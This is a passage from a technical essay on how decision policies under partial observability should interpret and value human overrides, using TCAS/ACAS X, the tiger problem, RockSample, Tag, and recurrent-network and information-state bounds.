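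A much lower figure comes from a Boston-area study cited in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011), where only 13 percent of responses met the TCAS design assumptions for both promptness and vertical speed. In another 64 percent, the aircraft moved in the right direction but not promptly or fast enough, so 77 percent complied by direction alone. In the remaining 23 percent, it moved the opposite way.

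These differences matter because the benefit of TCAS depends on compliance. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by about 62 if both have it and respond to their advisories. Airbus has developed an autopilot and flight-director function that helps crews follow them.

Some deviations are reasonable. In more than four years of monitoring in the United States, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that 51 percent of advisories involved aircraft flying in visual conditions with 500 feet of vertical separation, which is normal procedure. A pilot who can see the other aircraft may have good reason to stay level. According to Lee and Wolpert, pilots weigh the advisory against their instruments and what they see outside, and may ignore it if they think a collision is unlikely.

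The average harm from a deviation is therefore hard to estimate from radar data. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed each other with more vertical separation when pilots had followed the advisory correctly. But pilots choose which advisories to disregard, so the two groups of encounters may have differed from the start.

If frequent false alarms make pilots less willing to comply, then T depends partly on the policy that the designers computed from it. In simulations, ACAS X issued 40 percent fewer alerts than TCAS. This might make pilots more willing to follow it, but a calculation with fixed response probabilities can't include that effect.

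### Right actions, wrong prices

Even when the model is correct, QMDP can give a wrong estimate of how much an override reduces expected reward. The method assumes that the state will be fully visible after the next step, so it assigns no value to gathering information. The tiger problem is small enough to show the effect.

An agent that could see the tiger would open the safe door at every step and earn 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200. QMDP therefore adds 0.95 · 200 = 190 to the immediate reward of every action, whatever the agent has heard. Listening is worth −1 + 190 = 189 at every belief. Opening the door that is more likely to be safe is worth 145 at a belief of 0.5, 183.5 at 0.85 and 196.68 at 0.970. QMDP thus listens at the first two beliefs and opens a door at the third, exactly like the optimal policy. Its costs for overrides, however, are often wrong:

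| Belief | Order | Cost according to QMDP | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | open either door | 44.00 | 45.97 |
| 0.85 | open the likelier safe door | 5.50 | 9.54 |
| 0.85 | open the other door | 82.50 | 86.54 |
| 0.970 | listen | 7.68 | 0.70 |
| 0.970 | open the other door | 103.36 | 103.36 |

For the forced opening at 0.85, QMDP's estimated loss of 5.50 is the difference between the immediate rewards, −1 for listening and −6.5 for opening. But opening a door also makes the first sound worthless and gives up the second, which adds 4.04 to the true loss.

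QMDP makes the opposite error for the order to listen at 0.970. It counts the 7.68 of immediate reward that the agent forgoes but not the 6.98 that the agent's evidence will still be worth at the next step. A control panel that used QMDP's estimates would warn operators more strongly about the order to listen than about the forced opening at 0.85, even though the forced opening actually loses more than 13 times as much reward.

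QMDP and the optimal policy choose the same action only at some beliefs. QMDP opens a door whenever the belief is above 0.9. After the unreliable command in the previous section, one more agreeing sound raises the belief to 0.953, where the optimal policy still listens. Opening a door at that belief loses 0.64. An override can therefore expose a policy error that never appears in normal operation.

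QMDP does far worse after a small change to the problem that lets the agent also wait, for a reward of −0.5, without hearing anything. QMDP values waiting at 189.5, slightly more than listening, because it assumes that the tiger's position will be visible at the next step anyway. At a belief of 0.5, the agent waits forever and earns −10 in total, whereas the optimal policy earns 19.37. The agent would open a door only if it were ordered to listen first, and QMDP would score each of the first such orders as a loss of 0.5.

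ACAS X is probably less exposed to this defect, because its sensors take measurements every second whichever advisory it issues. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the policy sometimes delays an alert until it is clearer which will end up above the other. This delay does not show that the policy is acting to gather information, because waiting is optimal even in the fully observable version of the problem, where the aircraft's present positions are known but their future movements are still uncertain.

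The values in the table are still computed as if the state will be known perfectly from the next second onwards, so they tend to be too optimistic when the belief is spread over very different states. The difference between two averaged values is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much worse the expected outcome is when a pilot disregards an advisory, even if the advisory was the right one.

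### When the best continuation is still a collision

Kochenderfer and colleagues plot a simplified ACAS X policy by relative altitude and time to a potential collision. When both aircraft are level and fewer than five seconds remain, the best action is to issue no advisory, even if they are at the same altitude. The simplified model assumes pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, so an advisory would incur a penalty without changing the outcome. Katz and colleagues describe a similar region in which neither climbing nor descending can avoid the collision. The full ACAS X model allows for faster responses, so an alert can still be worthwhile with less than five seconds left.

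Suppose a pilot in the simplified model disregards a climb advisory 20 seconds before a collision and flies level. If the other aircraft also stays level, the encounter eventually reaches this region, where the aircraft collide even though the table still gives the optimal action.

The formula for a series of overrides still accounts for the loss if we treat the pilot's manoeuvre as the executed action. The loss arises in the seconds when the pilot flies level but a climb could still prevent the collision. Once no manoeuvre can help, V* − Q* is close to zero for all of them. A small V* − Q* at a given moment may therefore mean either that an override is harmless or that it is too late for the choice to matter.

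Limits on the available actions can lead to the same result. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, tested a system that advised only speed changes, so that aircraft could keep to a fixed route. If another aircraft approaches head-on at the same altitude, slowing down only delays the collision. The International Civil Aviation Organization requires a system equivalent to TCAS to reduce the probability of a near mid-air collision to at most 18 percent of its level without any system when the other aircraft has none, and to at most 4 percent when the other aircraft has one. The speed-only system did not meet these limits, even though its designers had optimized it in the same way as other versions of ACAS X.

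A guarantee against collisions needs a separate proof. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) identifies conditions under which an aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision, even if the other aircraft makes the worst possible moves within limits on its acceleration. Checking the ACAS X table directly would involve at least half a trillion cases, so the paper proves that certain regions are safe for a given advisory. The proof assumes that the pilot follows the advisory, though the pilot may climb harder than a climb advisory requires. It therefore covers unexpected behaviour by the other crew but not a refusal by the aircraft's own pilot. To cover a late response, the safe regions would have to be limited to states from which the aircraft could still escape after the delay.

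## Tag, RockSample and the prize-or-frog game: overrides that carry information

A pilot who flies level against a climb advisory may have seen that the other aircraft will pass well below. ACAS X has no variable for what the pilot saw, and the belief update in the tiger problem has no term for what an operator knows. An informed operator's override is evidence about the state, and a policy that does not use it keeps acting on the wrong belief.

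In the tiger problem, the operator's probability of picking action a after history h, Pr(a | h), cancelled out of the update. For an operator who can see part of the state it becomes Pr(a | s, h), which varies with s and has to stay in the formula:

b'(s') ∝ O(o | s', a) · Σ_s T(s' | s, a) · Pr(a | s, h) · b(s)

The sign ∝ means that the right side still has to be divided by its sum over all s'.

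### A veto in the tiger problem

Suppose the agent has heard the tiger twice on the left. Its belief is 0.970 and it is about to open the right door. An operator who can see into the rooms through a dirty window orders it to listen instead. Suppose also that operators veto an opening 95 percent of the time when it would be wrong and 5 percent of the time when it would be right. The probability that the tiger is on the left is then

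0.9698 · 0.05 / (0.9698 · 0.05 + 0.0302 · 0.95) = 0.628

Before the veto, the odds in favour of the left were 32 to 1, a probability of 0.970. A veto is 19 times as likely when opening would be wrong, so it cuts the odds to 1.7 to 1, a probability of 0.628. Following the order lowered the expected value by 0.70 at the earlier probability, where opening was the better action, but it loses nothing at the new one because listening is now best.

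If the next sound also comes from the left, the correct belief is 0.905. At that belief, opening the right-hand door has an expected immediate reward of −0.4, so the agent should listen again. A policy that ignored the veto has a belief of 0.995 and opens the door, because it calculates an expected reward of +9.4.

The harm is greater if the next sound comes from the right. The policy that ignored the veto still puts the probability that the tiger is on the left at 0.85, but the correct probability is 0.23. After one more sound from the left, it opens the right door, when the correct probability is 0.628 and the expected immediate reward is −30.9. Ignoring the veto loses 7.46 on average over all the sounds that may follow, provided the operator does not step in again.

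An operator who watches and lets the policy open the door also provides evidence. With the same percentages, the belief rises from 0.970 to 0.998. In the tiger problem this evidence comes too late to matter, because opening the door resets the problem, but in a longer task the policy could use it.

### Suggestions as observations

The calculation requires Pr(a | s, h), but designers rarely have statistics on how often an operator vetoes correctly. In *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022) derive a substitute from the agent's own policy. They assume that the suggester shares the agent's objective and that each suggestion depends only on the current state. The agent can then treat a suggestion as another observation and check in which states its policy would have chosen the same action.

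They propose two formulas for the probability of a suggestion a in state s. The *scaled-rational* model assumes that the suggester follows the agent's policy π, with full knowledge of the state, a fraction τ of the time:

Pr(a | s) = τ if a = π(s), and (1 − τ) / (|A| − 1) otherwise

Here |A| is the number of actions. The *noisy-rational* model makes better actions more likely without treating all inferior ones alike:

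Pr(a | s) = exp(λ Q(s,a)) / Σ_a' exp(λ Q(s,a'))

Q(s,a) is the action value when the state is known to be s. At λ = 0 every suggestion is equally likely and carries no information, and as λ grows the model approaches a suggester who always picks the best action.

Under the scaled-rational formula, one of the earlier overrides turns out to be the best action. The operator ordered the right door opened when the policy's belief that the tiger was on the left was 0.85, which lowered expected return by 9.54 on the policy's own information. With τ = 0.75, the order has probability 0.75 if the tiger is on the left and 0.125 if it is on the right, so it raises the belief to 0.971, at which opening the right door is optimal. The difference V*(b) − Q*(b,a) therefore measures the loss from an override only if the operator has no information beyond the policy's.

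Neither formula can account for the veto, however. A suggester who knows where the tiger is has no reason to listen, so both formulas give "listen" the same probability in both states, and the belief stays at 0.970. The evidence in a veto comes from the action the operator rejected, so the update has to condition on what the policy proposed as well as on what the operator ordered instead.

### What the suggestions achieved

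Asmar and Kochenderfer tested their method in simulation on two standard problems. In Tag, the agent chases an opponent around a grid and sees it only when both are in the same square. The opponent moves away 80 percent of the time and otherwise stays put. The reward is −1 for each move, +10 for a successful tag and −10 for a failed one. In RockSample, a rover knows where the rocks are but not which of them are good. The reward is +10 for sampling a good rock, −10 for sampling a bad one and +10 for leaving the map. The rover can check rocks from a distance with a sensor, which is less accurate for rocks farther away. The version in the table below has an 8-by-8 grid, four rocks near the corners and a penalty of 1 for each use of the sensor.

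SARSOP computed the policies, and all agents in a given problem used the same one. The simulated suggester applied this policy to the true state. The counts cover only suggestions that differed from what the agent was about to do.

| Agent | Tag: score | Tag: suggestions | RockSample: score | RockSample: suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores suggestions | −10.7 | – | 10.1 | – |
| Obeys, belief not adjusted for the suggestion | −1.6 | 3.7 | 16.9 | 8.4 |
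| Updates, scaled-rational, τ = 0.99 | −1.8 | 3.1 | 16.4 | 2.8 |
| Updates, noisy-rational, λ = 5 | −1.8 | 3.2 | 16.4 | 4.6 |
| Sees the true state | −1.7 | – | 16.7 | – |

Obeying suggestions and using them to update beliefs both bring the agent close to the score it would earn if it could see the state. The main difference is how many suggestions it needs. In RockSample, the scaled-rational agent, which updates its beliefs, needs a third as many as the obedient one, because a suggestion to drive to a particular rock also changes what it believes about that rock for the rest of the run. The reduction is smaller in Tag, probably because the opponent keeps moving and information about its position soon goes out of date.

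Updating also helped when only some of the suggestions arrived. In Tag, the updating agents then scored higher than the obedient one and needed fewer suggestions per step. This matters when one operator looks after several machines and can't watch each one all the time.

The agent could decline these suggestions. It first adjusted its belief in response to the suggestion, then chose its own action. In one example from Tag, the policy was about to go north when the suggester recommended west. The update moved probability towards the western squares, and the policy then chose west. With an override, the operator's action is executed regardless, so adjusting the belief can improve only the later steps.

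The obedient agent is the closest match to a policy under override. It follows an all-knowing operator's orders but infers nothing from them. Its RockSample score is excellent, but only because the operator corrects it 8.4 times per run. Nobody tested an agent that had to obey and also updated its belief. Judging by the correction counts, such an agent would probably need fewer corrections and do better than the obedient one after the operator left.

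### The prize-or-frog game: the opposite error

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows why the belief update fails if it treats every action in the log as a clue, including those the system chose itself.

In the prize-or-frog game, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but the recordings do not include what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

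Now the model has to play by itself. It does not know where the prize is, so it picks each box with probability 1/2. Say it picks box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = 1 · ½ / (1 · ½ + 0 · ½) = 1

It now predicts the prize with certainty, and would have done the same for box 2. But nobody has observed anything about the boxes, and the correct probability is still 1/2, because a choice made without knowledge of the prize is no evidence of where it is.

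The first calculation *conditions* on the action, treating it as observed. The correct one *intervenes*, treating the action as set from outside, which is written do(a). *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) explains the difference with a farmer's sprinkler that runs for longer in some seasons than in others. A farmer who finds it running for ten minutes learns something about the time of year, but a farmer who switches it on for ten minutes does not. In the prize-or-frog game, P(prize in 1 | do(opens 1)) is 1/2, because the choice no longer depends on where the prize is. The outcome is still ordinary evidence in both cases, so a model that opens box 1 and finds a frog may conclude that the prize is in box 2.

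In longer tasks this error can outweigh the evidence from the outcomes. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines. The best pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. Their expert picks the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Each time a model that conditions on its own choices plays machine 3, it multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to machine 1, by six. A loss divides those odds by only three, so playing machine 3 and losing still doubles them. In one of three sample runs, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In the three runs that treated past choices as interventions, the model tried several machines and then came to favour machine 1.

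Ortega and colleagues apply the same argument to language models. Suppose a person writes the first word of a text, the model adds the second and the person writes the third. The first and third words are evidence of what the person wants to say, while the second is an intervention. If the model treats its own word as the person's, it can mistake its own guess for a fact. This error makes little difference when later observations are informative, because they soon correct it.

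To avoid the error in training, the model has to act for itself and then learn what the expert would have done at the same point, so an expert must be available during training. In their account, learning to act from recordings alone is still an open problem when the recordings omit reasons the expert had, as a doctor's treatment records often do.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found that further training on a model's own attempts can reduce the error without such an expert. They trained a small network on experts who opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and the other five were set at random, but the experts knew all the correct settings. The network learned to predict that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches, even though it had only guessed. Training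 on its own attempts, with failures marked as failures, reduced the divergence between its predictions and the true probabilities from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of correct solutions rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, so the network had become better at predicting whether its guesses would work but not much better at guessing.

A network trained in this way learns that its own actions reveal nothing about what is hidden, so it might also disregard an informed operator's actions if they look the same in its input. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an action and its intervened version as two different symbols. With two possible symbols at each of three steps, this increases the number of histories from 8 to 64, and the network has to learn to interpret all of them.

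### What the log and the update need

An action chosen by the policy is only an intervention, but an informed operator's choice of action is also evidence about the state. The log therefore has to record who chose each action, because the same action can lead to different beliefs. Suppose the belief is 0.970 and "listen" is executed instead of opening. The belief stays at 0.970 if a timer made the substitution, but falls to 0.628 if the operator at the window made it.

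It also needs the action that the policy proposed, since the evidence in a veto comes from what the operator rejected. And it has to show when the operator was watching, because an opening that goes ahead without a veto is evidence only if the operator was watching at the time.

With these entries, a single formula covers every case. Write u for the proposed action and w(s) for the probability that the operator responds to u with the executed action a when the state is s:

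b'(s') ∝ O(o | s', a) · Σ_s T(s' | s, a) · w(s) · b(s)

If nobody is watching, w(s) is 1 for every state and the formula reduces to the ordinary update. The same happens if the operator acts for reasons unrelated to the hidden state, since w(s) is then constant and cancels. Otherwise, the designers have to supply w, which is a model of why the operator intervenes.

### Belief filters for language-model agents

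Most language-model agents work from a growing text log and keep no explicit belief, so such a formula can't be applied to them. *Belief-State Engine* instead places an ordinary Bayes filter outside the language model. After each step, the filter updates the probability of each state and gives the model a list of these probabilities. The model uses the list to choose an action, without seeing the log.

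In a test on the tiger problem with the language model GPT-4o, this agent opened the safe door in 38 of 40 episodes and earned an average reward of 3.06. A version that saw only the latest sound succeeded in 32 episodes and averaged −12.00. A version that kept a written description of its belief had exactly the same results as the one that saw only the latest sound.

The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, and the filter's interval, −4.41 to 8.24, includes zero, although the paper describes it as excluding zero. In a separate batch of 25 episodes, the same filter configuration succeeded 21 times and earned −9.23. On a second task, a simulated attack on a computer network, the differences in reward were inconclusive.

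An explicit filter would still be a convenient place to handle overrides, because an engineer can add w(s) to one line of the program. The published filter has no such term. It receives the action and the next observation, so an operator's veto has the same effect as a decision by the model. An operator's explanation also can't go directly into the chat, because the paper's guarantees require the language model to see nothing of the history except the belief. The filter has to process the explanation first.

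### Operators who are mistaken about the state

An operator may also override a correct action because of a wrong belief. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) studies teams in which a machine proposes each action and a person either allows it or replaces it. Both see which action is executed.

In one version of their model, the person expects the machine to act sensibly from the next step on. Such a person overrides action a exactly when

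V_h(b_h) − Q_h(b_h, a) > c

where b_h is the person's belief, V_h and Q_h are the values under the person's own model of the task, and c is the average effort of stepping in. The left side is the familiar cost of an action, but calculated from the operator's point of view. An override therefore shows that the operator expected to lose more than c by allowing the action. It does not show why.

The reason for an override may have nothing to do with the hidden state. One of their simulated drivers asks a car to go to a vegan restaurant, then takes the wheel when a doughnut shop comes close. The car can learn from this that the driver is easily tempted, but it learns nothing about the road. Once it has inferred this, the car takes a slightly longer route that avoids the shop, and the driver accepts the detour if taking over requires enough effort.

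RockSample is the harder case. Suppose the rover's sensor is accurate at a distance and the machine models it correctly, but the operator thinks it is nearly useless at that range. The machine plans to measure all the rocks from the starting corner and collect the good ones. The operator overrides this plan in order to drive up to each rock before measuring it. Two observers can see the same readings and still disagree about the state, which Çelikok and colleagues call the *belief alignment problem*.

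For illustration, suppose a distant reading is right 95 percent of the time, but the operator believes the figure is 55 percent. After one "good" reading, the machine's estimate of the chance that the rock is good is 95 percent, and the operator's is 55 percent. The operator would need 15 such readings in a row to reach the machine's estimate. At a penalty of 1 per reading, the 14 extra readings would add a penalty of 14, which exceeds the reward of 10 for a good rock.

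The machine could instead drive to the rock and measure it there, where both agree that the sensor is reliable, but the trip uses the time that the better sensor model was meant to save. Çelikok and colleagues prove a bound on how far apart the two beliefs can remain after a step. Random changes in the state and informative observations can both bring the beliefs together, while the operator's error about the sensor hinders this. Rocks do not change, so in RockSample only measurements can help. The paper's experiments all use fully visible states, so they do not measure how much the machine gives up in practice to align the beliefs.

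Updating the rover's belief as if the operator were informed makes matters worse here. If the operator stops the rover from collecting a rock because the reading came from far away, the update leads the rover to believe that the rock is probably bad. The operator's mistake can thus make a correct belief less accurate, and the rover may leave a good rock behind even after the operator has gone.

### Is a wrong model of the operator worse than none?

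One objection to the whole approach is that designers have to guess w(s), and a wrong guess may do more harm than ignoring what the operator knows. The table compares the two in the tiger problem, again starting from a veto at a belief of 0.970 with no further interventions. It gives the average loss relative to an agent that has the correct model of the operator.

| Operator | What the update assumes | Loss |
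|---|---|---|
| Informed, wrong 5 percent of the time | The veto carries no information | 7.46 |
| Vetoes for unrelated reasons | Informed, wrong 5 percent of the time | 2.99 |
| Informed, wrong 5 percent of the time | Never wrong | 59.34 |
| Vetoes for unrelated reasons | Never wrong | 99.74 |

The objection holds for the last two rows. An agent that assumes the operator is infallible takes the veto as proof that the tiger is on the right, so it opens the left door regardless of any later sound. Even when the operator is right 95 percent of the time, this loses eight times as much as ignoring the veto.

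A model that allows for mistakes does much better. If the veto meant nothing, an agent using this model listens a little longer than necessary and loses 2.99. With this model, ignoring all vetoes is better only if fewer than about 29 percent of them come from an informed operator.

In the scaled-rational model, τ similarly limits how much evidence a suggestion provides. Tag has five actions, so at τ = 0.99 a suggestion is 396 times as likely in a state where the policy would choose that action as in one where it would not. At τ = 0.75, the ratio is only 12. With a perfect suggester, lowering τ from 0.99 to 0.75 reduced the score in Tag from −1.8 to −2.4, a small loss in exchange for protection against a bad suggester.

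Asmar and Kochenderfer also tested imperfect suggesters. Even when more than half of the suggestions were random, agents that updated on them could do better than an unaided agent, whereas the score of the agent that always obeyed fell steeply. In another test, the suggester started with a 75 percent belief that each good rock was good and a 25 percent belief that each bad rock was good, but the agent still assumed that the suggester knew which rocks were good. The scaled-rational agent with τ = 0.99 scored 14.6 in RockSample, compared with 13.7 for the obedient agent and 10.1 for the unaided one. The noisy-rational agent with λ = 5 scored 13.4, slightly less than the obedient agent.

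These results answer only part of the objection, because the suggesters' errors were either random or biased towards the truth. No suggester was confidently wrong in the way that the operator who misjudges the sensor is. Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledge that their method is not resilient to bad actors, since a suggester with other aims can shift the belief towards whatever states would explain its suggestions.

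Repeated vetoes are a further risk, because an operator may make the same mistake twice. Suppose the agent hears the tiger twice more on the left after the first veto. Its belief rises to 0.982, it proposes to open the right door, and the operator vetoes again. The log entry is the same whether the operator has taken a fresh look or is standing by the first one. If the operator has looked again, the belief should fall to 0.741. If not, the second veto adds no information and the belief should stay at 0.982.

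Asking the operator would remove much of this guesswork. *Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization* (Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) describes a robot that accepts statements in a formal language, each with a probability. If a rescuer states that two victims are probably in the same room, the robot combines this with its sensor readings and from then on tracks their positions jointly. An operator in the tiger problem could likewise report having seen the tiger on the right, with 95 percent confidence, so the robot would not have to infer this from a veto.

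Even an explicit statement needs interpretation. If the 95 percent is based only on the view through the window, the agent should combine it with the sounds and arrive at 0.628 for the left, as before. But if the operator has already taken the sounds into account, the correct belief for the left is 0.05, and combining the two would count the sounds twice.

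## Recurrent networks and finite windows: overriding a policy that has learned its own memory

The belief updates so far all require the transition probabilities T and the observation probabilities O. A system that learns from experience usually has neither, so it has to summarise the history another way, and what the summary contains depends largely on its training.

The simplest summary is a *finite window*. The policy receives the last N actions and the observations that came with them, and ignores everything earlier. A *recurrent neural network* instead carries a list of numbers, its hidden state h, from one step to the next:

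h_t = u(h_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Another layer of the network turns h_t into action values. The function u has the same form as the belief update, which also combines an old summary with an action and an observation. But Bayes' rule gives the correct new belief after any action in the model, while training fits u only to the histories in the training data, and an override can produce a history unlike any of them.

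### The executed action as an input

Some recurrent policies receive only the observations. Without intervention, they lose no information, because the policy's last action followed from its last hidden state and the network can reconstruct that action internally. After an override, the network reconstructs the action the policy chose instead of the one the human substituted.

The four-square corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues, with the goal on the third square, shows how wrong the network's estimate can be. If the robot tries to go east once and does not see the goal, it is probably on the second or fourth square. If the policy would then go east again but the operator sends the robot west, and the robot still does not see the goal, it is on the first square with probability 0.90. A network without an action input updates as if the robot had gone east, so even if it computes the update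 exactly, it gives the fourth square a probability of 0.74. It then sends the robot west to reach the goal, and the robot most likely hits the end wall.

The same error occurs when a network's action input carries the proposed action instead of the executed one. Supplying the executed action may not be enough to fix it. If the two actions are the same at every step of training, the input only repeats what the hidden state already implies, and the network may learn to ignore it. The training data have to include steps at which the two actions differ.

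### What the hidden state comes to encode

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) investigated whether a network trained only to estimate action values accurately develops something like a belief. They trained five kinds of recurrent network with deep recurrent Q-learning, which adjusts a network so that its action values satisfy the Bellman equation as closely as possible on recorded steps.

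These networks do receive the executed action. At each step of training, the agent has a 20 percent chance of taking a random exploratory action instead of the network's choice, and the history records whichever action it took. An exploratory action is in effect an override by an operator without private information, so training exposes the networks to some overrides.

In the first environment, the T-Maze, the agent walks down a corridor of 50 or 100 squares and has to turn up or down at the end. A sign at the start shows which side has the treasure, and the other corridor squares all look the same. The treasure gives a reward of 4, while a wrong turn or hitting a wall gives −0.1. In the second, Mountain Hike, the agent tries to reach a summit but observes only its altitude, with noise. A harder version also hides which of four directions the agent is facing.

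Lambrechts and colleagues knew the models of these environments, so they could compute the belief separately, or approximate it with particles, and compare it with the network's hidden state. They measured the *mutual information* between the two, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. At 0 bits, the hidden state contains no information about the belief, and 1 bit is enough to distinguish two equally likely beliefs. They used another neural network to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information from samples.

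The 50-square maze has 102 states in which the agent still has to act. The optimal policy visits them equally often, so the mutual information can be at most log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. Across networks and stages of training, reward correlated with information about the belief, at 0.82 in this maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other environments. In the 50-square maze, no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

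Five bits is more than the optimal policy needs, since it takes only one to remember at the junction which way the sign pointed. Most of the rest probably encodes the agent's position. Because of discounting, action values depend on the distance to the treasure, so tracking position helps a network learn them, but wouldn't help one that only learned which action to take. The extra information is useful after an override, which may leave the agent somewhere the optimal sequence of actions doesn't cover.

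The networks also dropped irrelevant information. Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four variables that drifted at random, had no effect on the reward and appeared in the observations with noise. During training, the hidden states generally came to contain less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones. This continued long after the policy was optimal, so two networks that earn the same reward can differ in what they remember. One kind of network failed to learn the maze with four added variables, and it did not discard the variables.

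Discarding these variables is harmless because they don't affect the reward after any sequence of actions. The risk for overrides comes from discarding variables that matter only in places the policy avoids. Suppose a delivery robot passes a sign warning of flooding in a basement it never enters. Its training gives it little reason to remember the sign, so if an operator later sends it there, its hidden state may contain nothing about the water. The experiment included no such variable.

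An additional experiment with one kind of network, the gated recurrent unit, comes closest to testing overrides. Lambrechts and colleagues generated histories in which random actions replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the network's choices, and measured the mutual information again. It increased during training in every case, even when all the actions were random, but it was lower when more actions were random. They conclude that the hidden state generalises reasonably well to other histories.

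This result is encouraging, but it is averaged over whole runs and measures what the hidden state contains, not how well the policy acts on it. The levels are also hard to compare, because random actions change which states the agent visits and so how much there is to know. A direct test would force a few actions on a trained network, hand back control, and compare its later reward with that of the optimal policy starting from the exact belief. The T-Maze would suit this test because the exact belief is available.

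Such a test should include long interventions. In the T-Maze corridor, the trained policy goes right, and so do half of the exploratory actions, so only about one step in ten differs from the policy's choice. Ten such steps in a row would occur about once in ten billion attempts. Early in training, a poor policy produced more varied histories, but the training memory holds only 8,192 steps, so these soon drop out. A trained network has therefore been trained on many single overrides but hardly any of the long takeovers that are common in robot manipulation.

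### How good a summary has to be

In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) use how well the summary predicts to derive a limit on how much reward a policy can lose, whereas mutual information gives no such limit.

In the exact case, a summary of the history is an *information state* if, for any action, it predicts the next reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. The belief has this property, but a simpler summary may have it too. Suppose a machine wears out at random and its condition is visible only during an inspection. Its condition after the last inspection, repair or replacement and the time since then together form an information state. The system can track both without knowing how fast the machine wears. If a technician orders an extra inspection, the system records the new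 condition and resets the clock to zero.

A learned summary meets these requirements only approximately. Write σ(h) for the summary of history h, r̂ for the system's prediction of the next reward, and P̂ for its prediction of the next summary. The summary is an *approximate information state* with errors ε and δ if, for every history h and every action a,

|E[R | h, a] − r̂(σ(h), a)| ≤ ε

d(P(next summary | h, a), P̂(next summary | σ(h), a)) ≤ δ

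Here d is a distance between probability distributions. The calculations below use total variation, which Subramanian and colleagues define as the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no possible outcomes in common.

The designers can now solve the Bellman equation with summaries in place of beliefs. Write V̂ and Q̂ for the resulting values. Then, for every history and action,

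|Q(h,a) − Q̂(σ(h),a)| ≤ α, where α = (ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ)

With total variation, ρ is half the difference between the highest and lowest values of V̂. Each step adds an error of at most ε from the reward and at most γρδ from predicting the next summary, and dividing by 1 − γ sums these errors over all later steps. A policy that chooses the action with the highest Q̂ loses at most 2α compared with the optimal policy, because Q̂ may be up to α too high for the policy's plan and up to α too low for the best plan.

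These bounds apply to every history, no matter who chose the actions in it, so they still hold after an override. They also limit the error in estimating the value lost by an override, V* − Q*. Since V̂ and Q̂ can each be wrong by up to α, the estimate can be wrong by up to 2α.

For example, if γ is 0.95 and V̂ ranges over 9 points, as the optimal values do in the tiger problem, then ρ is 4.5. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, α is (0.1 + 0.95 · 4.5 · 0.01) / 0.05, or 2.9, and the policy loses at most 5.7. This bound is large relative to the tiger problem's starting value of 19.37, given that the predictions are nearly perfect.

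Worst-case bounds of this kind can be very loose, so a large bound doesn't show that a policy is bad. Subramanian and colleagues derive another bound for a memory that reproduces the belief to within a fixed total variation distance. In the tiger problem, with rewards of up to 100 in size, an error of 0.01 gives a maximum loss of 2,320, compared with 16,000 under the earlier bound that they improve on. An error of that size changes each probability by half a percentage point, which would not alter the best action at any of the three beliefs that the tiger policy normally reaches.

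### Average error and the error after an override

The requirement "for every history and every action" is hard to meet in practice. Training can't check every history, so it reduces an average error over the data, and Subramanian and colleagues themselves suggest minimising a weighted average of the squared errors. That average can be low even when errors on rare histories are large, and the histories that follow a forced action are rare if the training data come mostly from the policy running undisturbed.

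Suppose the average of δ over the training data is 0.01, and histories with a forced action make up 0.5 percent of the data. If the predictions are perfect everywhere else, the average error on the forced-action histories can be 0.01 / 0.005 = 2. This is the largest possible value of total variation, so the predictions after a forced action could be completely wrong even though the overall average error is low.

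The table compares the bound for this error with other cases. All rows use ε = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and ρ = 4.5, and assume the error is the same on all forced-action histories.

| What the designers know | Possible δ after a forced action | Value error at most | Policy loss at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ is at most 0.01 on every history | 0.01 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Average 0.01, forced actions in 20 percent of the data | 0.05 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
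| Root-mean-square 0.01, forced actions in 0.5 percent | 0.14 | 14.1 | 28.2 |
| Average 0.01, forced actions in 0.5 percent | 2 | 173 | 346 |

Squaring the errors helps because it gives large errors more weight. More data with forced actions helps even more. Reporting the prediction error separately for these histories also takes little extra work, and it would reveal a problem that the overall average hides. The separate figure would still be an average over the kinds of override that the engineers thought to include.

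The last row assumes that the large error persists for the rest of the run. If the prediction is completely wrong for only one step after the override and δ is 0.01 from then on, the value error is at most 0.1 + 0.95 · 4.5 · 2 + 0.95 · 2.9, or 11.4, and the policy loses at most 22.7. The possible loss from an override therefore depends heavily on how long the error in the summary lasts.

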